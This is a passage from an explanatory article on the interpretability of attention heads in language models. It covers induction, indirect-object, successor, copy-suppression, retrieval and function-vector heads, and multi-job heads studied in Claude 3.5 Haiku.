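The circuit doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it should also work on random ones. Elhage and colleagues gave their two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and its induction heads attended to the right places. They also checked the weights of these heads and found that the combined matrix in the formula above strongly favoured matches between identical tokens, and that the OV circuit favoured copying. Random repeated tokens have since become the standard test. *What Survives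 the Reset* (2026) counts a head as an induction head if, during the repeat, it gives on average more than 0.3 of its attention to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence. For previous-token heads, the threshold is 0.5 of the attention on the preceding token.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested whether induction heads depend on previous-token heads in larger models by removing the previous-token heads. Accuracy on artificial induction problems fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B and from 1% to zero in OLMo 1B, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heads didn't lower it. These drops fit the theory, but the intact models already got almost every problem wrong, so the result is weak evidence about how much induction depends on previous-token heads.

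A similar circuit appears in masked diffusion models, which are language models that fill in blanks and can read the text on both sides. In small versions, *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found first-layer heads that read the token to the left of the blank, others that read the token to its right, and induction heads in the next layer that use both. When the two neighbours favoured different answers, removing one of the first-layer heads shifted the prediction towards the answer that the other head supported.

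Two heads can also perform induction by query composition. The illustrated guide *Induction heads* describes a version in which the first head attends from the last "moon" to the earlier one and copies its position, 2. The second head's query then matches the next position, 3. This works only if the model keeps position information in the residual stream, where heads can move it, and such heads seem to form less easily. A model that passes the random-token test could be using either method.

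Researchers have also linked induction heads to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt. But most of the work described so far used small models or random tokens, and a large model completing an ordinary sentence could use a messier mechanism.

### "Aunt Sally" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues looked for the circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". An earlier analysis had shown that information flowed from the first "Sally" to the prediction, but not why the model attended to that token. To find out, they split the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

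The same two steps occur in the "Aunt Sally" example. First, some heads move information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where it activates features for "the last token was Aunt" and "this is the name of an aunt". Then later heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", and their output activates a feature that promotes saying "Sally".

The features that produce the attention are less abstract than those in the textbook circuit. In the first step, the heads' scores come mostly from a match between "first name" features at "Sally" and features at "Aunt" that respond to titles before names, including words like "Mr.". In the second step, the scores combine a general preference for names with a more specific match for names of aunts and uncles.

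Kamath and colleagues then removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name at "Sally", but only from the keys of the roughly 3 to 10% of heads that carried most of the information between the two tokens. They left the value that these heads would copy from "Sally" unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead. Without the mark from the first step, the later heads no longer retrieved the right name.

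No single head was responsible for either step. Kamath and colleagues suspect they had to change so many heads because others partly made up for the loss. When they froze the attention of the heads they weren't changing, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

Several matches can also contribute to one score. For example, after "Aunt Mary Sue" appears in a text, the model completes a later "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". "Mary" matches a feature for "the token after Mary", as in the textbook circuit, and the features for names of aunts and uncles match separately. The two contributions add up, and each favours "Sue" on its own. Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of position, which could matter if a text mentions several aunts.

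Previous-token heads can depend on meaning too. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 small (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero) is a standard example of a previous-token head. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) examined its attention from "went" to the preceding word, "John". Several components that responded to names contributed strongly to this attention, and ablating the main contributors suppressed it.

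### How GPT-2 small finds the indirect object

That head belongs to the best-known circuit in the field. Before 2022, researchers had mostly traced complete circuits in toy models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model preferred the correct name to the other 99.3% of the time.

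A simple rule gives the right answer: find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that carry out this rule and sorted them into seven classes. They worked backwards from the answer with path patching, a finer form of activation patching that replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the route into a later head's query.

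| Class | Writes at | Attends to | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | first "John" | A mark that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | The name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went", by matching the mark | The same information as the duplicate-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | second "John" | A signal that lowers the name movers' attention to "John" |
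| Name movers | final "to" | "Mary" | The name, which raises its logit |
| Negative name movers | final "to" | "Mary" | The name with its sign reversed, which lowers its logit |
| Backup name movers | final "to" | varies | Normally little, but they copy the answer if the name movers are gone |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. All three kinds of composition occur in this circuit. The induction heads' keys depend on the previous-token heads. The S-inhibition heads' values include output from the duplicate-token and induction heads, and the S-inhibition heads' own output changes the name movers' queries.

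The name movers copy the answer to the output, but other heads determine which name they copy. Wang and colleagues passed names through the OV circuits of the three name movers and found the input name among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These heads copy "John" as readily as "Mary", depending on which name they attend to. They copy "Mary" because the S-inhibition heads keep their attention off "John", and disrupting the S-inhibition signal moved attention back to the first "John".

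The S-inhibition heads can't produce a name either. They change where other heads attend, and they depend on earlier heads to detect the repetition. They mostly pass on a position. Wang and colleagues altered the position information in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads, and this did at least 88% as much damage as disrupting the S-inhibition heads. Changing which name was repeated, but not where, did less than 8% as much damage. The heads in this circuit therefore largely pass on pointers to where a name is instead of the name itself.

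The circuit also uses the induction heads' output as evidence that "John" is a repeat and to locate where the name first appeared. These heads still attend to "went", the token after the first "John", but the circuit doesn't need them to copy it.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the gap between the two names' logits was still 87% of its original size. But they then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found some for which the difference was nearly as large as the original gap. The full model evidently has other ways of getting the answer. It also depends on its MLP layers, which they left in place. The model could still do the task after losing any single MLP layer except the first, but not after losing all the later ones together.

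The circuit responds to repeated names rather than working out who received the drink. In the original sentences, the repeated name always belongs to the giver. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives her anything, so that both names were repeated. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the longer text wasn't the cause. The model still got most of the sentences with both names repeated right, and Wang and colleagues don't fully understand how.

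### Narrow channels between heads

Each head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 dimensions, but the heads in this circuit communicate through far fewer. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found this by breaking the heads' weight matrices into simple parts with the singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{64} s_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each part reads the stream along one direction, multiplies the result by a number and writes it along another direction. To see whether two heads are connected, we can measure how large the product of their matrices is compared with the matrices themselves:

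$$\text{composition score} = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert}{\lVert W_1 \rVert\, \lVert W_2 \rVert}$$

The score is high if the first matrix writes mostly in directions that the second one reads. But when the score was computed on whole matrices, pairs of heads that Wang and colleagues had shown to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs, because every head reads and writes a little in many directions.

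Merullo and colleagues could see the connections once they scored the 64 parts separately. One part of S-inhibition head 8.6 had a score with name mover 9.9 five standard deviations above that of the average part. Each of the other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant part, and duplicate-token head 3.0 had two. Removing the dominant part from one S-inhibition head usually reduced the name mover's bias toward the correct name by 7 to 14%.

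They then replaced the whole output of S-inhibition head 8.10 with a vector along its dominant direction, which discarded everything the head had read from the sentence. A single number, the vector's scale, was still enough to select a position. Scaling one way turned the name mover's attention away from the first name, and scaling the other way turned it away from the second, regardless of what the names were.

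Merullo and colleagues also patched three of these directions at once between pairs of similar sentences. This removed 97.5% of the model's average preference for the correct name, but switched its answer in only 35% of cases. The three directions carry much of the information the model uses to choose between the names, but don't fully determine its answer.

They found no such narrow channel between a previous-token head and an induction head. That may be because an induction circuit has to pass on the identity of any token in the vocabulary, which takes a wider channel than a choice between two positions.

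The same channel limits what the model can do with longer lists. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a list of things to buy, then the same list in a different order with one item missing, and asked for the missing item. With one direction, they could steer the name mover only towards the first or last item. With three directions from the S-inhibition heads, they could also steer it towards the items in between, because each item had its own region in the three-dimensional space. When the list reached about nine or ten items, the regions became small and broke up.

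Setting the three numbers to suit the position of the correct item raised accuracy from 64% to 86% on lists of three items. On lists of eight, it reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on lists of four. This method requires knowing where the answer is, so it isn't a practical fix. But the results suggest that the model often fails because it sends a poor signal through the channel, and that on long lists the channel also has too little capacity.

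Wang and colleagues thought the signal recorded the position of the first "John". According to a later paper, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs*, it depends on whether the name comes before or after "and". In the original templates, the name's position determines which side of "and" it is on, so the earlier experiments couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

The signals also depend on the order of the names. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt by searching for the smallest set of signals whose removal would stop a head attending to a token. Most signals used a single direction. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on which name came first. If the text says "Jack and Kelly" and Jack is the giver, four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that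 Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair", and name mover 9.9 attends to her because of that mark. If the recipient comes first, that mark can't identify her, and the same name mover relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

One head can perform the same step for different reasons, and a list of the heads in a circuit may not show this. The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the signals themselves, because one language model generated them and another evaluated them. In that evaluation, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a meaningful description, but only 31% did in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

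### Facts that no single head picks out

The circuits described so far work in series, with one head's output changing what a later head does. Heads can also work in parallel, each raising the score of the right answer along with those of several wrong ones.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The prompt contains two clues. "Colosseum" suggests Italy, but also Rome. "Country" suggests Italy, but also Spain and every other country. Suppose that some heads respond to the first clue and others to the second, and that they add these invented amounts to the logits:

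| | "Italy" | "Rome" | "Spain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that read "Colosseum" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Heads that read "country" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If these were the only three candidates, either group alone would give "Italy" a probability of 47%, tied with a wrong answer. Together they would give it 79%, and neither group needs the other's output as input.

Chughtai and colleagues found four mechanisms that combine in this way. Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the logits of things associated with it. Relation heads attend to "country" and raise the logits of many countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both. MLP layers at the last position raise the logits of many countries, much as relation heads do. The boundaries between the types of head are partly arbitrary. A head counts as a subject head if the subject contributes at least ten times as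 much as the relation to the head's direct effect on the correct answer, and as a relation head if the reverse is true.

The wrong answers are visible in the model's output. For the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" has the highest logit of the words checked, followed by "Albania" and then "Rome". Some subject heads respond when their information is irrelevant. One raises the logit of "basketball" whenever the subject is Michael Jordan, even when the prompt is about which country he is from. This head alone would give a wrong answer, but the rest of the model raises the logits of countries, so the error does little harm.

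One of the mixed heads shows the addition on a small scale. On "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the head's input from the relation raises "games" by 1.08 and "basketball" by 1.03. Its input from the subject raises "basketball" by another 0.40, putting it ahead of "games".

Over 106 prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, not counting several components that pushed against the answer. Chughtai and colleagues also cut each mechanism's direct path to the logits and measured the increase in loss, which is higher the less probability the model gives the right answer. They left the indirect paths alone so that later components wouldn't make up for the missing output. The results for three kinds of question were:

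| The prompt asks for | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country a landmark is in | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| The sport a person plays | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| A food's main macronutrient | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

All four mechanisms contribute to answering each kind of question, but very unevenly. The model barely relies on the pure subject heads for the sport questions, presumably because mixed heads supply the same information.

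Adding up partial evidence can still implement an exact rule. Chughtai and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only for multiples of 6, although neither component tests for divisibility by 6. The sum is less strict when a model recalls facts, because a strong enough association with the subject could outweigh the evidence from the relation.

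This work also points to a gap in the account of the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues measured the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John", so anything that raised both logits equally cancelled out. Their circuit explains why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it expects a name at all. Chughtai and colleagues argue that expecting a name is also important for predicting the next word.

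Parallel and serial mechanisms can occur together. The subject heads can read "Italy" from "Colosseum" only because earlier MLP layers have added such facts to the residual stream at that word. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, one relation head raises the logit of the correct sport while attending only to the relation. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that an earlier head had moved information about the athlete to the word "sport". When they blocked attention from the relation to the subject, the relation head raised the logits of the same set of sports for every athlete.

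Questions that combine two facts need longer chains. Franco and colleagues traced how Google's Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Heads first connect "state" with "containing", and "containing" with "Dallas". Later, an MLP layer adds a feature to the final "is" that makes a head in layer 18 attend to "Dallas" and bring "Austin" to the end of the text. Without the MLP layer's output, that head would have attended elsewhere. The method doesn't trace what causes the MLP layers' outputs, so it doesn't show how much of the step from Dallas to Texas to Austin happens inside those layers.

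## What specialised jobs have single heads been found to do?

The heads in the indirect-object circuit are named for what they do in one kind of sentence. Researchers have also looked for heads that do the same job across many kinds of text. The best-documented jobs are continuing a sequence, suppressing a repeated word, retrieving a detail from a long document, and passing on information about which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate.

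### Successor heads

A successor head takes a token from an ordered sequence and makes the model more likely to predict the next one, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "4" after "3". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

"Successor Heads: Recurring, Interpretable Attention Heads In The Wild" uses OV circuits to identify heads that map a token to the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday". The test passes a token through the model's first MLP layer and then through a head's OV matrix, and checks which member of the sequence gets the highest logit. The paper tests days, numbers, number words, ordinals, months, letters, and abbreviated days and months. A head counts as a successor head if it ranks the correct successor above every other member of the sequence for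 more than half of the tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0 scored eight times as high as the next best head.

This test assumes that the head attends to the right token, which the QK circuit has to find in real text. For example, when the model is about to number the third item of a list, the head has to attend to the "2" that began the second item. Gould and colleagues collected 64 passages of this kind and removed each head's direct contribution to the output, one head at a time. In all 64, removing head 12.0's contribution reduced support for the correct number the most.

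One head can handle so many sequences because the first MLP layer puts their tokens into a common form. After that layer, a token's vector is roughly the sum of a part for its place in the sequence and a part for the sequence it belongs to. "February" is roughly "second" plus "month". Using sparse autoencoders, Gould and colleagues found ten features that correspond to the last digit of a token's place, so that "2", "32", "twelve" and "February" share a feature. When they subtracted the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head promoted "eighth".

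The MLP layer doesn't do the counting itself. Predictions decoded from its output completed common phrases, such as "time" after "first" or "morning" after "Sunday", and were the successor less than 1% of the time. Editing the digit features didn't work for days or letters, so the head may use other information for those sequences.

A head may attend like a successor head without being one. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, took three models with about a billion active parameters each and picked the five heads in each that attended most selectively to the latest item in a sequence. Removing them from OLMoE 1B-7B lowered its accuracy at continuing sequences by 2 percentage points, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 21 points on average. In OLMo 1B, removing the chosen heads lowered accuracy by 81 points, and removing random ones lowered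 it by 58. Xu selected the heads by where they attend, not by what their OV circuits write, so the result isn't evidence against the successor heads that Gould and colleagues found, but it does show that attention patterns are a poor way to look for them.

### Copy suppression

If earlier layers in GPT-2 small predict a token that has already appeared, head 10.7 attends to that token and lowers its logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that the head does this on ordinary text, and that this explains its role as a negative name mover in the indirect-object circuit, where it lowers the logit of the correct name.

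Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. If "love" has a logit of 5, "war" has a logit of 4, and these are the only candidates, the model gives "love" a probability of 73%. If head 10.7 then attends to "love" and subtracts 2 from its logit, "war" gets 73% instead. The head only makes the repeated word less likely, and has no information that "war" is right.

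The QK condition is met when the token that the model currently predicts matches a token earlier in the text, and it relies on query composition. McDougall and colleagues checked this on the weights by building a query from each token's unembedding vector and comparing it with the keys of all tokens. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the token's own key scored highest. They also checked the OV circuit and found that, for 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token made its own logit one of the ten that fell the most.

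To measure how much of the head's behaviour this rule explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does outside the rule. At each position, they kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered the attended token's own logit. On a large sample of web text, the reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original head's direct effect on the model's output probabilities. Few other heads' behaviour on ordinary text has been explained so fully, though the researchers can't predict exactly when or how strongly this head will act.

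The same rule explains why head 10.7 works against induction on repeated random tokens. The induction heads predict a token that has appeared before, and head 10.7 suppresses that prediction. If researchers had tested the head only on names or only on random tokens, its job would have seemed specific to that test. McDougall and colleagues found similar heads in GPT-2 medium and weaker versions in Pythia models, but they don't know why models develop them.

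### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads copy details from a long text into the answer. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for them with the "needle in a haystack" test, which hides a sentence in a long, unrelated document and asks the model about it. In one example, the hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in sunny weather as the best way to spend time in San Francisco.

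A head counts as copying a token if it attends most strongly to that token in the needle while the model writes the same token in its answer. Its retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens it copies, so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues call a head a retrieval head if its average score is at least 0.1. In the models they studied, from four families, only about 3 to 6% of heads qualified.

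Disabling the 50 heads with the highest scores, about 5% of all heads, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50%, while disabling random heads did much less damage. Without the high-scoring heads, the models still wrote fluent sentences but got details wrong, for example by recommending a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. With fewer heads disabled, a model might recall the sandwich but leave out the park.

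Disabling these heads also affects tasks other than finding planted sentences. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, it lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23%. On standard knowledge and mathematics tests, it made little difference when the model had to answer immediately, but performance fell considerably when the model wrote out its reasoning first, apparently because it could no longer retrieve details from the question.

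The score measures what a retrieval head copies but not how its QK circuit finds the right place. It also doesn't separate retrieval from induction very well. Once the model has written "eating a", an ordinary induction head can find "a" in the needle and attend to the next word, "sandwich", which would raise its score. The harder step is first finding the needle when the question shares few words with it, which presumably depends on earlier layers identifying what information is needed.

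Some models depend more than others on a few heads for retrieval. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, trained models to produce their normal answers rather than the answers they gave with their retrieval heads disabled. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on a long-text benchmark from 46.4 to 48.7, compared with 47.0 when random heads were disabled instead. Qwen3-8B gained 0.9 points, slightly less than it did with random heads. Ma and Okazaki attribute the difference to retrieval scores, which are concentrated in a small set of heads in Llama but not in Qwen3.

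### Heads that mostly attend to the first token

Wu and colleagues found that when a model failed to find the needle and made something up, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token of the text. A head that attends to the first token usually adds little to the residual stream.

Many heads are in this state most of the time. Xu reports that heads which attend mainly to the first token make up 43 to 78% of all heads in models with about a billion active parameters. But such a head isn't necessarily idle. In one task, the model is given text such as "Anna lives in Paris. Ben lives in Rome. Anna lives in" and has to name the right city. The five heads in OLMo 1B that attended most selectively to that city were all first-token heads by Xu's classification. Each was then removed on its own. Accuracy fell by 6, 10 and 17 points when three of them were removed, rose by 13 points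 when another was, and barely changed when the last was.

### Function-vector heads

A model given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:" will usually continue with "slow" without being told to give opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found a few heads that carry information about the task from the examples to the end of the prompt.

To find them, they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated a task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on properly matched examples and measured how much more probable the right answer became. In GPT-J, a model with 448 heads, they kept the ten heads with the largest effect across many tasks. At the end of the prompt, these heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples ("cold" and "small" here). Todd and colleagues added up the heads'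 average outputs to get a function vector for the task $t$:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{h}^{\,t}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads and $\bar{h}^{\,t}$ is a head's average output on prompts for that task.

Adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without any examples. GPT-J's average accuracy across six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and French translation, rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector restores. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences, raising the share of completions of 'The word "x", means' that contained the antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%.

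The function vector is an average over prompts that ask about different words, so it can't contain the answer for "fast". It specifies the task, and later layers have to produce "slow". Consistent with this, Todd and colleagues found that adding the vector worked in the early or middle layers but had little effect in the late ones, where too few layers remained to carry out the task.

Later work suggests that this set of heads is less definite than it sounds. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads by how much their output on a task differs from their usual output. In one comparison, only two of the ten heads it chose were also chosen by patching. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) used 16 to 80 heads per model, depending on the model's size, but this method couldn't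 get Google's Gemma 3 models to perform tasks without examples.

### Which heads account for in-context learning?

Function-vector heads and induction heads are the two candidates for explaining in-context learning, a much broader ability than numbering a list.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Across 34 models, this measure improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. When they changed the architecture to shift when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. In small models, removing the heads at test time greatly reduced in-context learning.

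Olsson and colleagues also found induction heads that did more than copy literally, and suggested that the same mechanism could match tokens that are merely similar. This would let it continue a pattern of examples as well as a repeated phrase. They considered their evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models but mainly correlational for large models, where they warned that something else forming at the same time could be responsible.

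Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention on repeated random tokens, and a function-vector score, based on the patching test. The top 2% of heads on each score were mostly different heads, with no overlap in seven models and 5 to 15% in the rest. The scores were still related, since in most models the top heads on either score ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

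Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some that carry function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran a second version of the ablation in which they removed induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They tested the models with ten-example prompts on 19 tasks, separate from the 26 they had used to find the function-vector heads.

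In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

The result was reversed on the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Much of the dispute therefore comes from using one name for two abilities. Getting better at predicting a long document depends partly on noticing names and phrases that recur, which induction heads are good at. Working out a task from ten examples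 often requires an answer that appears nowhere in the prompt, so induction heads cannot copy it.

But the comparison wasn't quite even. Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their effect on answers to prompts with examples, and induction heads for their attention on random tokens. The final test used separate tasks, so the function-vector heads weren't fitted to them, but we would still expect heads chosen for their effect on this kind of prompt to matter more for it. Function-vector heads also can't explain how the ability begins. In the Pythia models, accuracy on these tasks started to rise when induction heads appeared, around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Some function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training.

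### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Copying involves at least two kinds of head. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that some heads copy one token at a time, while others copy the meaning of a whole word. If the next word to copy is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", the token-copying heads attend to "window". The concept-copying heads attend to "ane", because a word's meaning is usually available to the model only at the word's last token.

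The second kind was found by patching each head's output just before a multi-token word and checking whether this made the word's second token more likely. A head that raises the probability of "p" before the model has written "window" probably carries information about the whole word.

Feucht and colleagues then removed each kind of head and gave the models lists of ten words to copy or convert. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

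| Task | Without concept-copying heads | Without token-copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
| Copying nonsense tokens | Little change | Fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

The model could copy English words using either kind of head, so a test with only English words would have made both kinds look unimportant. With 32 token-copying heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased sentences it had been copying exactly, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a shorter, equivalent expression. The two kinds of head were less clearly separated in Pythia-6.9b.

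Concept-copying heads also differ from function-vector heads, although in each of the two Llama models, one head ranks first on both scores. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the concept-copying heads while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child". When they patched the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model still translated the second prompt's word, but into English.

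Translating a word from examples therefore takes at least two kinds of head, one to carry the meaning and one to carry the output language, and later layers must still find the word that fits both. The other heads also work on a wide range of inputs, but each performs only one step and depends on the rest of the model. A successor head can handle months because the first MLP layer represents "February" much as it represents "2", and head 10.7 can suppress almost any token, but only after earlier layers have predicted it.

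## Does a head do the same job on all text?

Names such as "name mover" and "successor head" mostly come from tests that researchers design to bring out one behaviour. They find the heads that matter for the test and name them after what they do there. Text like that in the test is usually a tiny share of what a model processes, so the name may leave out most of what a head does. Kamath and colleagues label heads by their role on the prompt they are studying, and say they generally don't expect this to be a head's only role on more varied text.

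To check whether a head's name is accurate, we have to look at the head on ordinary text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for this in *HeadVis*, which Anthropic released in May 2026. The tool collects passages from a large, varied dataset, sorts them by how strongly the head attends, and shows which tokens it attends to. It can also split the head's attention scores and output into contributions from features. The researchers used it on four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

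### An induction head that matches rhymes

The first head attended from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". A textbook induction head wouldn't do this, because "gleam" hadn't appeared before. The attention score came mainly from a match between two features. The feature at "gleam" represents an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the feature at the line break represents a newline after an "ee" sound.

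The OV circuit then copied the line break, just as it copies tokens in literal induction. This made the model more likely to end the line after "gleam", as the poem had done after "dream". Only the QK circuit was unusual, because it matched a sound instead of a token. The same head also performed ordinary induction on repeated words like "I'm".

Luger and colleagues found other heads that match a word with its translation or antonym, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. Induction heads in early layers often respond only to exact matches, while those in the middle layers also respond to looser ones.

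The usual tests for induction heads miss these looser matches. Luger and colleagues scored each head by how strongly it attends, on ordinary text, to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. That score counts only exact matches, as does the standard test on repeated random tokens. A head that mainly matches rhymes or translations could therefore score low even if it often performs induction.

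### One head with three unrelated jobs

Another head got its name from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters on the current line, work out the width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word will fit. The researchers tested it on prose rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Some early heads help measure the width by counting the characters between consecutive line breaks.

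On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that one of these line-width heads has three jobs:

- At a line break, it attends to the previous line break. This is the job it was named for.
- In a year from 1000 to 1999, which the model splits after the first digit, it attends from the second token to the first. For example, "1776" becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- In a long word that the model splits, such as "interpret" and "ability", it often attends from the later part to the earlier one.

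These three jobs accounted for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at. Researchers call a head polysemantic if it does several unrelated jobs and monosemantic if it does only one.

Jobs that look different to a person could still be the same computation in the head, if its weight matrices turn the different tokens into similar vectors. To test this, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where it wrote the most, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for the three jobs.

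They treat these clusters as a hint rather than proof, because vectors can differ in ways that don't affect the attention score. As a more direct test, they suggest building three heads that each do one of the jobs and checking whether their outputs add up to the original head's output.

Even when a head's job has been identified correctly, the head may not do it on every relevant input. In individual examples, one head attended from the end of a year because a feature for the token "1" matched a feature for the three digits after it. This suggested that the head handled every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, it attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Testing only 1776 and 1945 would have missed this limit.

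A head can do several jobs and still let later layers distinguish them, because its output has many dimensions. It could write about years along one direction and line width along another, and the years wouldn't affect a later component that reads only the second direction. A single MLP neuron always writes along the same direction, so if it responds to both years and line breaks, later layers need input from other neurons to distinguish the two. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head separates its jobs by itself or shares them with other heads. Sharing may be common, since *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a layer's query and key weights into parts and finds that most of them extend across all the heads.

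### One broader job behind a narrow name

Kamath and colleagues had earlier studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers multiple-choice questions. One question was what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Near option B, the model had a feature for "correct answer". A few heads attended to that position from the end of the prompt, especially when another feature indicated that the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature at option B and added it to A or C.

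Luger and colleagues looked at one of these answer-selection heads on ordinary text. None of the passages where it was most active contained a multiple-choice question, which is unsurprising because such questions are rare. The head also helped the model classify the sentiment of a text and continue a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the OV circuit copied something from the attended token, and the QK circuit matched a feature meaning roughly "this is the relevant content" with one meaning "about to produce that content".

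The features differed from case to case. For example, the feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question never appeared together with the one for relevant sentiment. The head might therefore have one job, or many jobs that follow the same pattern.

This time, principal component analysis didn't help, because the queries, keys and outputs formed no clusters. Luger and colleagues instead passed features through the head's key weights to see which came out similar. Two features can be completely different in the residual stream but the same after this step. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but if $W_K$ keeps only the first number, both become 1.

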